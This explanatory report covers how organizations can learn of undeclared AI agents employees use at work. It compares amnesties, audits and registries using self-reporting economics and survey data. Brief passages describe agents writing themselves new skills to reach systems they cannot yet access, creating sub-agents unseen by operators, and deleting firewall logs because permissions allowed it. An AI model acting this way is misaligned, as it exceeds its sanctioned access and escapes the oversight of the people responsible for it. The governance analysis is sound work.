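# Getting honest disclosure of unsanctioned AI agent use inside organizations

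## What undeclared AI agents are and how an organization can learn of them

An undeclared AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions, and that an employee uses for work without telling the people who oversee such software. For example, an analyst at an insurance company might set up a personal agent on a small home computer over a weekend. On Monday the analyst connects it to the work email account and the customer database so that it can read questions about claims, look up policies and draft replies. The agent does this well, and a month later it sends routine replies without asking and has written a script that copies new customer records into a spreadsheet every night. The manager has noticed that the analyst answers email faster, but nobody else in the company knows that the agent exists.

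An undeclared agent may never cause harm, but if it sends a customer's medical details to the wrong address, the security team will not know where to look. While the company does not know about the agent, it cannot decide whether to approve it, narrow its access or switch it off. Employers who want to learn of such agents can ask their staff, search for the agents, or offer an easy way to register them. Their advisers disagree about where to start, and in particular about whether an amnesty for people who come forward reveals more agents than an audit.

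### From answering to acting

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) says in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that there is no consensus on what an agent is. It says agents commonly plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. Canale and Soulis (2026) needed a testable definition for *Detecting Shadow AI* because they were building a program to find agents on Windows laptops. They count software as an agent if it reaches a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that act on its surroundings, such as a command line, a browser or the file system.

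An agent differs from a chatbot in that it runs in a loop. A chatbot produces text and stops, and a person decides what to do with it. In an agent, the model's output is an instruction, such as to search the database for a policy number. The surrounding program executes the instruction and returns the result to the model, which produces the next instruction, until the task is finished or something interrupts it. The same model can be used for both. A commercial coding assistant is an agent by this definition, as is a script of a few dozen lines that somebody wrote in an afternoon.

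IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, which is what its tools and permissions allow it to do, from its autonomy, which is how much it decides without a person. The analyst's agent could send email from the first day, but over the month the analyst stopped checking its drafts. This greatly increased the risk without any purchase, installation or new access right that an IT department might have noticed.

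Agents in companies usually run with the access of whoever created them, according to *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (Elsayed and Jones, 2026), which draws on interviews with ten AI governance practitioners and a survey of 370 executives. Both researchers work for Credo AI, which sells governance software. One interviewee in healthcare described an employee with clearance for patient records who builds an agent and shares it with a colleague who has no clearance. The colleague can then get at the records through the agent. According to IT Pro's *You cannot manage what you do not know*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in September 2026 that hackers who exploit a flaw in an agent gain the data, services and privileges that the agent legitimately has.

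The attacker can also be a colleague, who does not need to break into anything. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, describes an agent that installs security patches and has broad rights to change files. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to, regardless of who asks.

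An agent connected to a mailbox also keeps working while its owner is on holiday, whereas pasting a document into a chatbot is a single event. Forrester's *Ready For OpenClaw To Pry Into Your Environment And Grip Your Data* describes a popular example, OpenClaw, a free personal assistant that people run on their own hardware and use through ordinary chat apps. It monitors inboxes and calendars and sends briefings without being prompted each time. Some users say it also writes new skills for itself when it needs to use a system it can't yet access. Enthusiasts buy a small computer just to keep it running day and night.

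Finally, an agent can leave things on a machine that nobody approved. Canale and Soulis list scripts, scheduled tasks, software packages and connectors. Some of these call a language model themselves and can create more such items, and the two researchers propose a model of runaway growth based on this. The Australian Signals Directorate adds that agents may create sub-agents in ways that their operators do not always see. So the analyst could report the agent in good faith and still forget the nightly script, or never have known about it.

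### Approval and knowledge are separate questions

People usually discuss undeclared AI agents under the heading of "shadow AI", a term derived from "shadow IT", which has two different definitions. One, which Canale and Soulis take from the research literature, covers any software or hardware that employees use without formal approval from the IT department. The other, from NCSC guidance of July 2023, depends mostly on whether the organization knows about the asset. JD Supra's *UK NCSC publishes guidance on shadow IT* summarises it as covering assets that are in business use but missing from the organization's records or out of line with its IT processes.

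An agent is unsanctioned if someone uses it for work without the approval the organization's rules require. It is undeclared if its user has not reported it to the people responsible for overseeing it, even if they would have approved it. An agent can be only unsanctioned, only undeclared, both, or neither, and the insurance analyst's agent could be any of these.

In the simplest case, the company has approved the agent and the analyst has registered it, including its database connection. In another, the company has bought the same product for drafting documents, and the analyst has connected it to the customer database without telling anyone. This undeclared use is easy to miss because any list of software will correctly show an approved product. In a third case, the analyst has told the security team about an agent that nobody approved. The agent is still against the rules, but the team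 can now look at it, restrict it, or let it run while they decide. An amnesty moves undeclared agents into this category. The agent in the opening example is both unapproved and undeclared, which is the case most people have in mind when they talk about shadow AI.

People also leave agents undeclared for different reasons. Canale and Soulis designed their detector mainly for the well-intentioned employee who installs an agent to get more done, often without knowing that a policy exists, and for the builder whose home-made agent has no product name. They distinguish these two, who aren't trying to hide anything, from the evader, who renames programs or runs the agent inside a virtual machine to avoid detection. NCSC's *Shadow IT* likewise attributes most unofficial technology to staff who can't get a task done with the approved tools, or whose requests for better ones go through a slow or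 useless process. Forrester adds that users may not understand the difference between an AI application and a personal agent. Somebody who thinks of OpenClaw as a chat app will honestly answer "no" when asked about agents.

Some employees know the rule on AI agents and take no technical steps to hide their use, but never mention it. A promise not to punish is aimed at them. It does little for employees who have never heard of the rule and so don't know they have anything to disclose. Those employees need to be told that the rule exists and what it covers.

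### Ways of finding out

An organization can ask employees to disclose unauthorized AI use in several ways. TechTarget's *4 strategic approaches to effective shadow AI governance* describes an AI amnesty as a voluntary programme, usually with a fixed time frame, in which employees disclose such use without punishment and say which tools they use, for what, and with what business data. The promise not to punish covers past use and normally has limits. Self-report credit is a standing rule that reduces, but does not remove, the penalty for anyone who comes forward before being found. Non-punitive reporting is a permanent channel in which the organization promises, within stated limits, not to use a report to discipline the person who made it.

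An audit is a search for agents that does not rely on users coming forward. Much of it is technical discovery, in which software scans laptops, networks and accounts for traces of agents, but people can also check purchase records or inspect a team's workflows. Forrester half-jokingly suggests watching for a wave of requests for Mac minis.

The remaining approach is to require registration before an agent can work. IMDA recommends that one central system issue and track every agent's identity and permissions, and that each identity be traceable to a person, a department or a supervising agent. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a proposed scheme for governing the identities of AI systems, requires a business justification, a named owner, a security review and a registry entry before deployment. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends refusing access to any agent or cryptographic key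 missing from the registry, and periodically comparing the registry with the agents actually running.

This works where the organization controls access, but it does less about an agent that logs in with the analyst's own password. It also depends on requests being handled quickly, given what the NCSC found about slow request processes. The drug company MSD, one of IMDA's case studies, sorts agents into five levels by how much they can do unsupervised. Agents at the lower levels get a light, quick review, and only those at the higher levels wait for a full architecture review.

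### The two positions

One reason to ask employees first is that they may know about undeclared agents before the organization does. Compliance Podcast Network's *The 30-Day Shadow-AI Amnesty* argues that line employees are often the first to know that work has drifted outside approved channels, well before any committee does. If the compliance department starts with a threat, they will say nothing, and the company loses its best source. A credible promise not to punish them gives them a reason to speak, though it need not cover reckless or prohibited conduct. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes New Guidance on Shadow IT* quotes an NCSC researcher making a similar point about shadow IT in general, warning that when an employer blames or punishes staff, their peers become reluctant to admit their own workarounds and the employer sees even less. Users can also explain what an agent is for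 and which decisions depend on it. In the United States, asking also leaves a record for prosecutors, whose guidance on judging corporate compliance programmes gives weight to whether employees feel comfortable raising concerns.

Those who favor searching for undeclared agents before asking employees about them argue that some people will not disclose their use. Browne, a former security chief turned company founder, argues in *You Can't Govern What You Can't See* that oversight cannot depend on self-reporting, because shadow AI bypasses it. An employee who does not know the policy will not report a breach of it, and no one can report a script that an agent wrote unprompted. Forrester says users "will not self-regulate". Canale and Soulis argue that finding tools must come first, because an organization cannot phase out, replace or take over a tool it has not found.

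An organization can look for undeclared agents without immediately punishing the people who use them. Canale and Soulis's detector doesn't block anything because, they argue, blocking without visibility drives people to channels that are harder to see. When it finds an agent, it shows the user a notice about the company's policy, which the user must acknowledge.

### Coverage, and why a list of tools falls short of it

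To compare an amnesty with an audit one needs to know how much each leaves out. Coverage is the share of the agents actually in use that the organization knows about:

coverage = known agents in use ÷ all agents in use

Suppose a company's register (its list of known agents) has 50 entries, 10 of them for agents that nobody runs any more, and 160 agents are in use. The register covers 40 of the 160 agents in use, or 25%. If a campaign then doubles the number of known agents in use to 80 while the total in use grows to 400, the register looks much more complete, but its coverage has fallen to 20%.

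A count of tools is an unreliable measure of how many agents are in use. Canale and Soulis note that Microsoft's security software treats each combination of user, device and type of agent as a separate agent. By that definition, a single coding assistant on 300 laptops is one line in a list of tools but 300 agents in use, each with different access. A software inventory also misses home-made agents, because it shows only the general-purpose language they are written in. Some of the software it does list may be unused.

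The deeper difficulty is that nobody observes the total number of undeclared agents, so an organization cannot tell what share of them it has found. SecureWorld's *Shadow AI's Next Act* quotes a security chief on a finding that 74% of organizations discovered more AI tools than they had expected, but the figure does not show how many tools remained undiscovered. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) reports interviews with 32 managers and specialists at 27 organizations, who described unofficial chatbot use everywhere but no shadow agents. That could mean either that there were no such agents or that none had been found.

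Measuring coverage by counting agents gives an agent that tidies a calendar the same weight as one that approves payments. A company could reasonably prefer to know about one payment agent, even if it missed ten calendar agents. This is one reason to consider what disclosures contain as well as how many arrive.

### What a useful disclosure contains

A disclosure is useful when the people who receive it can act on it without first having to investigate. "Someone in claims uses OpenClaw" is too little to act on. For the insurance analyst, a useful disclosure might look like this:

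| Field | The analyst's answer | What the company can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The analyst; no deputy | Know whom to ask, and name a successor |
| Purpose | Answers routine claims questions and sends the replies unreviewed | Judge what a mistake would cost |
| Data | Names, policy numbers, letters with medical details | Check its privacy duties |
| Permissions | The analyst's own login to email and the customer database | Cut access down to the task |
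| Model used | A commercial model, through a reseller, on a personal account | Find out which firms receive the data |
| What it has created | A nightly script and a spreadsheet of customer records | Deal with what would outlast the agent |

Published lists overlap heavily with this one. The Compliance Podcast Network's intake form for an amnesty covers what the tool is, who owns it, where people use it, what data it touches, what decisions it may influence and what controls already exist. Elsayed and Jones propose an "agent card", similar to a nutrition label, that adds the other tools and agents the agent interacts with, its level of autonomy, and evidence that it has only the access its job requires. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide for small and medium-sized companies, splits ownership between a business owner and a technical owner. This makes sense when the person who benefits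 from an agent could not repair it.

The row on the model matters more than its place in the table suggests, because a company subject to European data protection law must know who processes the personal data it holds. Canale and Soulis point out that an agent may reach its model through the developer's own service, a reseller, a relay under an unrelated name, or a copy running on the laptop itself. The row on creations is included because what an agent sets up can keep running without it. For example, switching off the analyst's agent would not stop the nightly copying of customer records.

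Every extra field, though, gives people another reason to put the form aside. The Compliance Podcast Network recommends keeping the intake short and leaving the investigation for later. Elsayed and Jones propose that governance software fill in much of the card from the agent's platform and settings. It seems right to split the work between the analyst and the software, because the analyst is the best source on what the agent is for but quite possibly a poor one on what it can do. An analyst who has only asked the agent to look up customers may honestly report that it reads the database, when its login also allows it to change the records.

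## What economic theory says about coming forward

An employee who discloses an unsanctioned AI agent lets the company decide what happens to the agent and perhaps to the employee's own job. Economists have modelled this kind of choice since the early 1990s, mostly for polluters and tax evaders. Their models show which terms of an offer matter and why the same amnesty could succeed in one company and fail in another, but they can't predict how many people in a company will disclose that they use an agent.

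### When reporting is cheaper than silence

The standard model comes from two economists at Harvard Law School, Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. Each person in it decides whether to do something that benefits them and harms others. An authority examines people at random, so that each faces a chance p of examination, and it charges any violator it finds a penalty F. A violator who keeps quiet therefore expects to pay pF on average. The authority also makes an offer: anyone who admits the act pays a penalty r straight away and escapes examination. A violator who cares only about the average cost will report if

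r ≤ pF

Suppose the fine is 1,000 and the chance of examination is one in ten. Silence costs 100 on average, so a violator will confess if the penalty for doing so is at most 100. Halving the fine for people who confess still leaves them paying 500, so nobody comes forward. The discount has to be at least 900, and larger if detection is less likely. Kaplow and Shavell thought that many real schemes offered too small a reduction where the chance of punishment was low.

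If the authority sets r equal to pF, violators expect to pay the same whether or not they confess. The harmful act is then no more attractive than before, but the authority saves the cost of examining those who confess. It still has to examine people who don't, since one person's confession does not clear anyone else. Kaplow and Shavell extend the idea to employers. A firm can spend less on policing its staff and dismiss fewer of them if it treats those who admit to drug use or pilfering more gently than those it catches.

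The optimal r in this model is above zero, because if people could always confess without penalty, nothing would deter them from the act. The model therefore supports self-report credit as a standing rule, but not a permanent full amnesty. This objection doesn't apply to a surprise amnesty that covers only past conduct, because people made their choices before they knew of it.

The result rests on strong assumptions: that violators know the act was a violation and know both p and F, that an examination always uncovers the truth, that the authority carries out the examinations it has announced, and that confessing costs nothing beyond r. Kaplow and Shavell relax several of these. People who dislike risk will accept a somewhat higher r, because they prefer a certain penalty to a gamble. If examinations sometimes go wrong, self-reporting saves even more, since the authority needs more examinations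 to deter people. The cost of processing reports reduces the savings, because the authority pays it for every confession, whereas without self-reporting it would have dealt only with the violators it caught. For minor acts, processing reports can cost more than self-reporting saves, which is an argument for keeping minor uses, such as an agent that tidies a calendar, off the form.

They also offer three explanations for why real violators so often stay silent. The discount may be too small, some people underestimate the risk or don't realise what they have done, and others know from their own circumstances that detection is unlikely. All three also apply to employees who use agents. For example, someone who wrote their own script, with no product name, probably has good reason to think that a software inventory will miss it.

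### What an employee stands to lose

An employee deciding whether to admit using an agent considers more than fines. They may lose some standing with a manager or colleagues, and the company may take the agent away. The following adaptation of Kaplow and Shavell's condition includes both losses. Its numbers are invented for illustration, and one unit might be a day's pay.

Let s be the loss of standing, V the value of the agent to the employee, and q the chance that the company takes the agent away after a disclosure. If the company finds an undeclared agent by itself, the employee pays the penalty F, loses the same standing and certainly loses the agent. Then:

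cost of disclosing = r + s + qV

cost of silence = p(F + s + V)

Take F = 50, s = 5 and V = 40.

| Situation | p | q | r | Cost of disclosing | Cost of silence | The employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full amnesty, weak detection | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 25 | 9.5 | Stays silent |
| Same, but disclosed agents usually stay | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 9 | 9.5 | Discloses |
| Full amnesty, better detection | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 25 | 28.5 | Discloses |
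| Better detection, but a reduced penalty | 0.3 | 0.5 | 20 | 45 | 28.5 | Stays silent |

In the first case the company has promised not to punish anyone and the employee still says nothing. The promise removes r, but most of the cost of disclosing is the even chance of losing a useful tool. Setting the two costs against each other and solving for r gives the highest penalty at which the employee will still disclose:

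r ≤ pF − (1 − p)s − (q − p)V

The first term comes from Kaplow and Shavell. The second reflects the employee's standing, which they are certain to lose by disclosing but lose by staying silent only if the company finds the agent. The third depends on whether the employee is more likely to lose the agent by disclosing or by staying silent. With weak detection and an even chance of losing the agent, the right-hand side is −15.5, so the company would have to pay this employee a bonus of 15.5 to come forward. If detection improves to 0.3 and the chance of losing the agent falls to 0.1, the right-hand side rises to 19.5. The company could then impose a penalty of up to 19.5 for past use, and the employee would still come forward.

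The same formula suggests which agents an amnesty will bring in. With weak detection and an even chance of losing the agent, a full amnesty attracts only people who place little value on their agent (1.25 or less). The agents people rely on, which probably do the most work with the most data, stay hidden. If the detection rate rises to 0.3, everyone who values their agent at up to 57.5 comes forward.

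This is a crude picture of a person because it leaves out conscience and the relief of no longer hiding something. An approved agent may also be worth more than a secret one, because its owner can ask IT for help. But the loss of standing may be much larger than 5, and later evidence on how people judge colleagues who admit to using AI bears on its size. The formula doesn't apply to employees who don't know they have anything to disclose.

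### Why an amnesty needs an audit

If employees believe the company will never find their agents, they risk nothing by staying silent, and any loss of standing from disclosure will keep them quiet. In the example, a full amnesty works only if the employee puts the chance of detection at about 26% or more. If the company lets people keep nine in ten of the agents they disclose, about 9.5% is enough. Raising the penalty is less practical. With a 10% chance of detection and an even chance of losing the agent, the penalty would have to rise from 50 to 205 before the employee came forward, and few employers have a punishment that severe for installing software.

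An audit without an amnesty also does badly. Suppose the company finds 30% of undeclared agents and imposes the full penalty of 50 on anyone it learns has one, even if they confessed. An employee who discloses then loses 75, while one who stays silent loses 28.5 on average, so nobody discloses and the company learns only of the 30% it finds. Adding a full amnesty reduces the loss from disclosing to 25, so every employee with these numbers comes forward. Real employees differ, so the true gain would be smaller, but many owners can still decide to report their agents even when the company finds only a minority of them. Browne's objection that shadow AI bypasses self-reporting is strongest where detection is weak or staff don't know the company is looking.

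An employee's decision to come forward depends on how likely they think they are to be caught, so a company that quietly installs good scanning software gets no extra disclosures from it. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) discusses a brokerage firm that tapes its dealers' calls to catch fraud. The dealers often can't tell whether a call is being taped, and may doubt that anyone will listen to the tape. Employees would disclose more agents if the company announced its scan and shared the results than if it ran a better scan without telling them.

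Kaplow and Shavell argue that a suspect who confesses when the police have little evidence should get a large reduction in punishment, and one who confesses when the case is nearly complete should get a small one. For an employer, this means offering amnesty before scanning for unsanctioned agents. Employees whose agents the scan has found have nothing left to disclose, and those whose agents it missed may conclude that they are safe.

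The company also can't stop searching once disclosures start to arrive. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, compare a regulator to a peacetime army, which has to pay for its readiness even if it never fights. *Creating incentives for industry self-policing* (2000), an evaluation of the US Environmental Protection Agency's policy of reducing penalties for firms that report themselves, concludes that self-policing reduces inspection costs but doesn't eliminate them, because the threat of inspection has to stay credible.

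Disclosure may also be partial. Pfaff and Sanchirico warn that firms may report their milder violations in the hope that the regulator will overlook the serious ones. An employee could likewise register an agent that drafts emails and keep quiet about one that approves payments. When Kaplow and Shavell extend their model to acts of differing harm, the authority most often examines people who report nothing, less often those who report minor acts, and never those who report the worst acts. Exempting the last group makes sense for penalties, since someone who has admitted the worst act has nothing graver to hide. It makes less sense for agents, because a company wants to inspect a payment agent for what it might do next, however honest its owner has been.

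### The value of hearing early

So far, the company's only gain from a disclosure has been that it no longer has to search. Kaplow and Shavell add in a footnote that early news of a toxic spill can make it easier to limit the damage. The economist Robert Innes later built a model around this point, in which violators who report themselves can clean up every time, while those who stay silent clean up only if the authority catches them.

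With agents this may well be the larger gain. If the insurance analyst discloses in the first week, the nightly script has copied only a few days of customer records, but by an annual audit it may have copied a year of them. The employer therefore has reason to offer better terms than the saving on searches alone would justify, at least for agents that handle sensitive data. It also has reason to care how fast people report, and a penalty that depends only on whether they reported does not encourage speed.

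### Why people avoid looking

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, violators know what they have to confess, but the owner of an AI agent may not. To find out, an analyst would have to check the agent's permissions and look for scripts it has left behind, and a manager would have to ask the team. Whether they look depends on what happens to people who find something to disclose.

Pfaff and Sanchirico studied this problem for firms that have to comply with complicated environmental rules. During a costly review of its Colorado brewery, Coors discovered that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. It told the state, which then sought more than $1 million in fines for violations it would never have known about without the company's review.

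In Pfaff and Sanchirico's model, a firm must pay to investigate what harm it is causing before it can decide whether to repair it. Investigating leaves evidence that makes the regulator more likely to find any harm that remains. They show that ordinary fines based on harm lead firms to investigate too little, for two reasons. First, investigating may uncover problems that would cost more to fix than the harm they do, and the firm will then be fined for them more often. Second, a firm that doesn't investigate is so unlikely to be fined that it gains little from finding and fixing the problems that are worth fixing.

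Pfaff and Sanchirico's basic remedy is to fine firms less if they have investigated, whether or not they go on to disclose or repair what they found. In one example, the regulator catches 30% of violations at firms that have investigated and 15% at firms that haven't. For a harm of 30, the fine would be 100 for a firm that had investigated and 200 for one that hadn't. Both would then expect to pay 30, so investigating would no longer raise a firm's expected fine. Because a regulator can't easily see how thoroughly a firm has investigated, Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest using signs such as whether the violation came to light through the firm's own audit papers. They also propose an added penalty for harms that the firm would have fixed if it had known about them. This reverses the usual approach in criminal policy, which tends to punish a firm more if it knew about a harm and didn't fix it.

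Many workplace rules probably have the fault Pfaff and Sanchirico describe. If the analyst checks the agent, finds that it can alter customer records and reports this a week later, the company can say the analyst knowingly left it running for a week. An analyst who never checked can claim not to have known. A better rule would treat failing to check as the more serious offense and treat whatever an honest check finds as minor.

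The same difficulty arises one level up, between a company's management and its staff. Arlen (1994) named it in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, and Arlen and Kraakman illustrate it with a calculation. A firm must pay a fine each time the government detects a wrong by an employee. Without monitoring, five employees commit a wrong and the government detects each with a probability of one in five, so the firm expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, three employees do, but the probability of detection rises to one in two, so the firm expects to pay one and a half fines plus the cost of monitoring. The firm is better off not monitoring, and doubling the fine makes monitoring even less worthwhile.

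This happens whenever monitoring raises the firm's expected fines more by exposing wrongdoing than it lowers them by preventing it. Arlen and Kraakman would make part of the penalty depend on whether the firm did its duty to monitor, investigate and report. They would keep a residual penalty even for firms that did, because a firm that pays nothing has less reason to prevent wrongdoing. Early field evidence fits this. In a study of American states' self-audit laws, Guerrero and Innes found that limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution and sweeping immunity raised it.

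A department head can face the same problem as the firm. If senior management counts every undeclared agent in the claims department against its head, a head who asks staff about agents creates evidence for a bad review. The amnesty promised to staff won't help, because it doesn't cover the head, whose cooperation the company needs. The company would do better to judge department heads mainly on whether they ran the check properly. Senior management faces a similar problem with regulators and courts, since a list of undeclared agents that handled medical data is also a list of possible breaches of privacy law.

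### Amnesties that people expect

In *The Economics of Tax Amnesties*, Malik and Schwab (1991) model taxpayers who are unsure, when they file, how much evading tax will trouble them. Some later wish they had been more honest, and an amnesty lets them report the income they left out. But the more likely people think an amnesty is, the less income they report in the first place, so a government has to weigh that lost revenue against what the amnesty brings in.

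*The desirability of a permanent tax amnesty* (Andreoni, 1991) considers the extreme case of an amnesty that is always available and that everyone knows about. The US tax authority had such a policy from 1919 to 1952, promising immunity from prosecution to evaders who came forward and paid. In Andreoni's model, people choose how much income to hide, then have good or bad luck with their finances, and then decide whether to take the amnesty or risk an audit. People who have had bad luck can no longer bear the risk, so they confess.

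A standing tax amnesty increases cheating, as critics fear, but only among people who think they may use it. When they do use it, the government also recovers tax that they would have evaded anyway. In Andreoni's worked example, everyone starts to cheat once the amnesty exists, yet revenue still rises if more than half of the population was cheating before. By analogy, the case for a standing amnesty on agents is stronger where undeclared use is already common, because there are fewer rule-followers whom the amnesty could lead to break the rules.

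One weakness of the analogy with tax amnesties is that a government still benefits from tax paid a year late and can charge interest on it, whereas an agent registered a year late has spent that year reading mail and moving data unmonitored. If staff learn that the company holds an amnesty every January, someone who builds an agent in March has good reason to skip the approval process and wait. For agents, a penalty that starts small and grows with the delay seems better than repeated amnesties.

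Andreoni also shows that nobody takes an amnesty if nothing has changed since they chose to cheat, because people who could foresee everything and still cheated will go on preferring to cheat. An employee who has run an undeclared agent for six months has already decided that silence is worth the risk, and an email announcing an amnesty may not change that. Something else has to change at the same time, such as a new scan, a quicker route to approval, or a frightening mistake by the agent.

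### One amnesty against a growing stock

These models treat the violation as something already done. Agents keep appearing, and the model of runaway growth that Canale and Soulis propose allows for this. It counts unapproved "artifacts", meaning the scripts, connectors and other items that agents and their users leave behind. If X is the number of these this month, then

X next month = (1 − δ + σφ)X + ρA

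Here A is the number of employees using unapproved agents, and each of these employees creates ρ artifacts a month. The company retires a share δ of existing artifacts each month, because it finds them or because people abandon them. A share φ of the artifacts can create others without a person's help, and each of those creates σ new ones a month.

If σφ is smaller than δ, the stock of artifacts levels off once adoption does. If σφ is larger, artifacts multiply faster than the company retires them, and the stock grows exponentially even if no more employees take up agents. Canale and Soulis illustrate this with each user creating half an artifact a month. The stock grows without limit when δ is 0.05 but settles at ten artifacts per employee when δ is 0.15, which is still ten times the level they show for traditional shadow IT.

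A one-off amnesty reduces X and leaves the rest of the equation alone. Suppose everyone uses agents, there are ten unapproved artifacts per employee, and an amnesty brings half of them under management. With Canale and Soulis's illustrative values, the effect wears off as follows:

| Share retired each month | Right after the amnesty | Later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 (stock levels off) | 5 per employee | About 7.5 after 14 months, 9.2 after three years |
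| 0.05 (stock keeps growing) | 5 per employee | Back to 10 in about six months |

In the second case, an amnesty that succeeded by ordinary standards has delayed the buildup by half a year. To have a lasting effect, it would have to change one of the rates. A permanent reporting channel or regular scans would raise δ, and good approved tools would reduce A. Restricting what agents may install or schedule would reduce ρ and σ. A one-off amnesty can still be a sensible start if the company uses it to set up a reporting channel and learn what people are building. Even then, an approved agent no longer counts toward the stock of unapproved artifacts but may keep adding to it, which the equation ignores.

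Nobody knows whether any real company is above the threshold. Canale and Soulis say the parameters are unknown, and they know of no measurement of σ, the rate at which artifacts create others on their own. Their equation also puts no limit on growth, whereas a real company would run short of useful tasks or computing budget. But the conclusion about amnesties holds even if growth is much slower than exponential. As long as employees keep setting up agents, even a complete list starts going out of date as soon as the amnesty ends.

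## What surveys and interviews show about adoption and concealment

The economic models assume that employees weigh the downsides of disclosing their AI use against the downsides of staying silent. When researchers ask workers why they use AI without saying so, some describe this kind of calculation. Others say that the rules were unclear, that AI is just another tool, or that nobody asked. Almost all of this evidence concerns chatbots and similar tools, so it is a better guide to how people think about disclosure than to how many agents they run.

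### Why people go around the IT department

*Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT* (Klotz, Kopper and colleagues, 2019) reviews research on technology that employees and departments set up for themselves. It distinguishes shadow IT, which people hide from the IT department, from business-managed IT, which a department runs openly with the IT department's agreement. An amnesty is meant to turn shadow IT into business-managed IT.

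Their review sorts the causes into motivators, enablers and missing barriers. A motivator is a reason to want something else, such as an approved system that does the job badly. An enabler makes it easy to act on that wish, as cheap online services did. A missing barrier is an absent rule or control that might have stopped the person. AI has probably changed the enablers most. Ten years ago, an insurance analyst who wanted software to answer claims emails would have needed a programmer or a purchase order, so somebody else would have known. Now the analyst can build it alone over a weekend by describing the task to an AI in plain words.

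Employees' reasons for using unapproved tools can also change while the use continues. *Shadow IT Transformation in the Post Pandemic Digital Workplace*, a later review of 67 studies, describes employees who first used such tools for convenience, then to keep the business running during the pandemic, and later to improve how they worked. It reports shadow IT adoption of 30 to 40% before the pandemic and 41% in 2022, only slightly above the earlier range, and cites projections that it could reach 75% by 2027.

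### How people excuse themselves

Someone can accept a rule in general and still find a reason why it doesn't apply to them today. Criminologists call this neutralization. Siponen and Vance (2010), in *Neutralization*, applied the idea to employees who break information security rules. They looked at six kinds of justification, which the insurance analyst might put like this:

| Justification | What the analyst might say |
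|---|---|
| Denial of responsibility | "Nobody ever explained the policy to me." |
| Denial of injury | "No customer has been harmed." |
| Defense of necessity | "I couldn't have met the deadline any other way." |
| Condemnation of the condemners | "Whoever wrote this rule has never handled a claim." |
| Appeal to higher loyalties | "I did it for the team." |
| Metaphor of the ledger | "I've worked late all year, so I've earned this." |

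People rarely admit to breaking security rules, so Siponen and Vance described a fictional employee who breaks one and asked respondents how likely they would be to do the same. Respondents who accepted the justifications were more likely to say they would. Once they controlled for the justifications, Siponen and Vance found that fear of formal punishment did not predict the answers. Silic, Barlow and Back (2017) tested the theory on shadow IT among employees of four organizations and looked at both intentions and actual use. The ledger justification predicted both.

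These results are hard to reconcile with the economic models, in which behavior depends heavily on the expected penalty. But they concern the decision to break a rule, and the decision to admit it afterwards may depend on other things. Employees may also have ignored the penalties because they thought nobody enforced them. Later research on deterrence in information security has produced inconsistent results, and some researchers suspect that national culture is part of the reason. This evidence is too weak to conclude that detection doesn't matter.

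Neutralization makes an amnesty harder to word, because an offer of forgiveness means little to an analyst who thinks the rule was silly and breaking it did no harm. That analyst might still answer a plain question about which tools they use and whether any of them act without a person checking.

### Whether the same motives hold for AI

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed 48,340 people, 32,352 of whom were working, in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. The online panels broadly matched each country's adults by age, gender and region. The University of Melbourne ran the study and shared the cost with KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm that sells advice on managing AI. The university says its researchers worked independently.

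The survey's figures fit the old explanation that approved tools are missing or poor. 70% of employees said they use free public AI tools for work, and 42% said they use tools from their employer. People could choose more than one answer, so some use both. The survey does not show whether employees had asked for something better or how long they had waited, so it doesn't test whether the NCSC's complaint about slow request processes applies to AI, though it may well.

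Time pressure also matters. In organizations that use AI, about 67% of employees said it had made work more efficient, and 48% worried about being left behind if they didn't use it. Employees who felt more strain at work also reported more careless or inappropriate use, though the correlation was moderate (0.31) and either could cause the other. In *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (Hwang, Wong and colleagues, 2026), freelancers said that their clients cared more about prompt delivery than about how the work was done, and that they risked losing jobs to cheaper competitors. About 79% of them used AI.

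Many employees don't know what the rules are. In the Melbourne survey, 41% said their organization had a policy or guidance on generative AI, 6% said it banned such tools, 34% said it had no policy, and 19% didn't know. Among AI users, 56% had used AI at work without knowing whether they were allowed to. These people might not think an announcement about "unauthorized AI" referred to them.

Employees' belief that they know better than the IT department is harder to measure. Gillespie and colleagues found that inappropriate or careless AI use was more common among employees under 35, those with high incomes and those with AI training, even after allowing for how often they used AI. The rate was 63% among people with training and 46% among those without. They suggest that some of these employees feel their knowledge or seniority entitles them to decide for themselves, but the survey had no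 question about this. Trained employees were also more likely to check AI's output regularly, which suggests that their inappropriate use reflects confidence as much as carelessness. If the same holds for agents, the people most able to build them may be among the least inclined to ask permission, and training alone won't make them ask.

### How many people conceal their use

The Melbourne survey had separate questions that roughly measure three things headlines about shadow AI tend to conflate: using a tool that the employer didn't approve, breaking a policy, and keeping quiet about it.

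| What employees reported | Share | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Using free, public AI tools for work | 70% | Whether the employer had approved them |
| Using AI "in ways that contravene policies or guidelines" | Almost half | Which rule they broke and how serious it was |
| Using AI "without knowing whether it is allowed" | 56% | Whether the employer would have said yes |
| Hiding AI use or presenting AI content as their own | 57% | From whom they hid it |

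The 57% figure combines two questions, one about how often people had "avoided revealing" their use of AI tools and one about how often they had presented AI-generated content as their own, but the executive summary says that over half of employees do both. Neither question mentions a manager or employer. Somebody who removed a chatbot's stock phrases from an email to a customer could report doing both, even if their manager had bought the chatbot.

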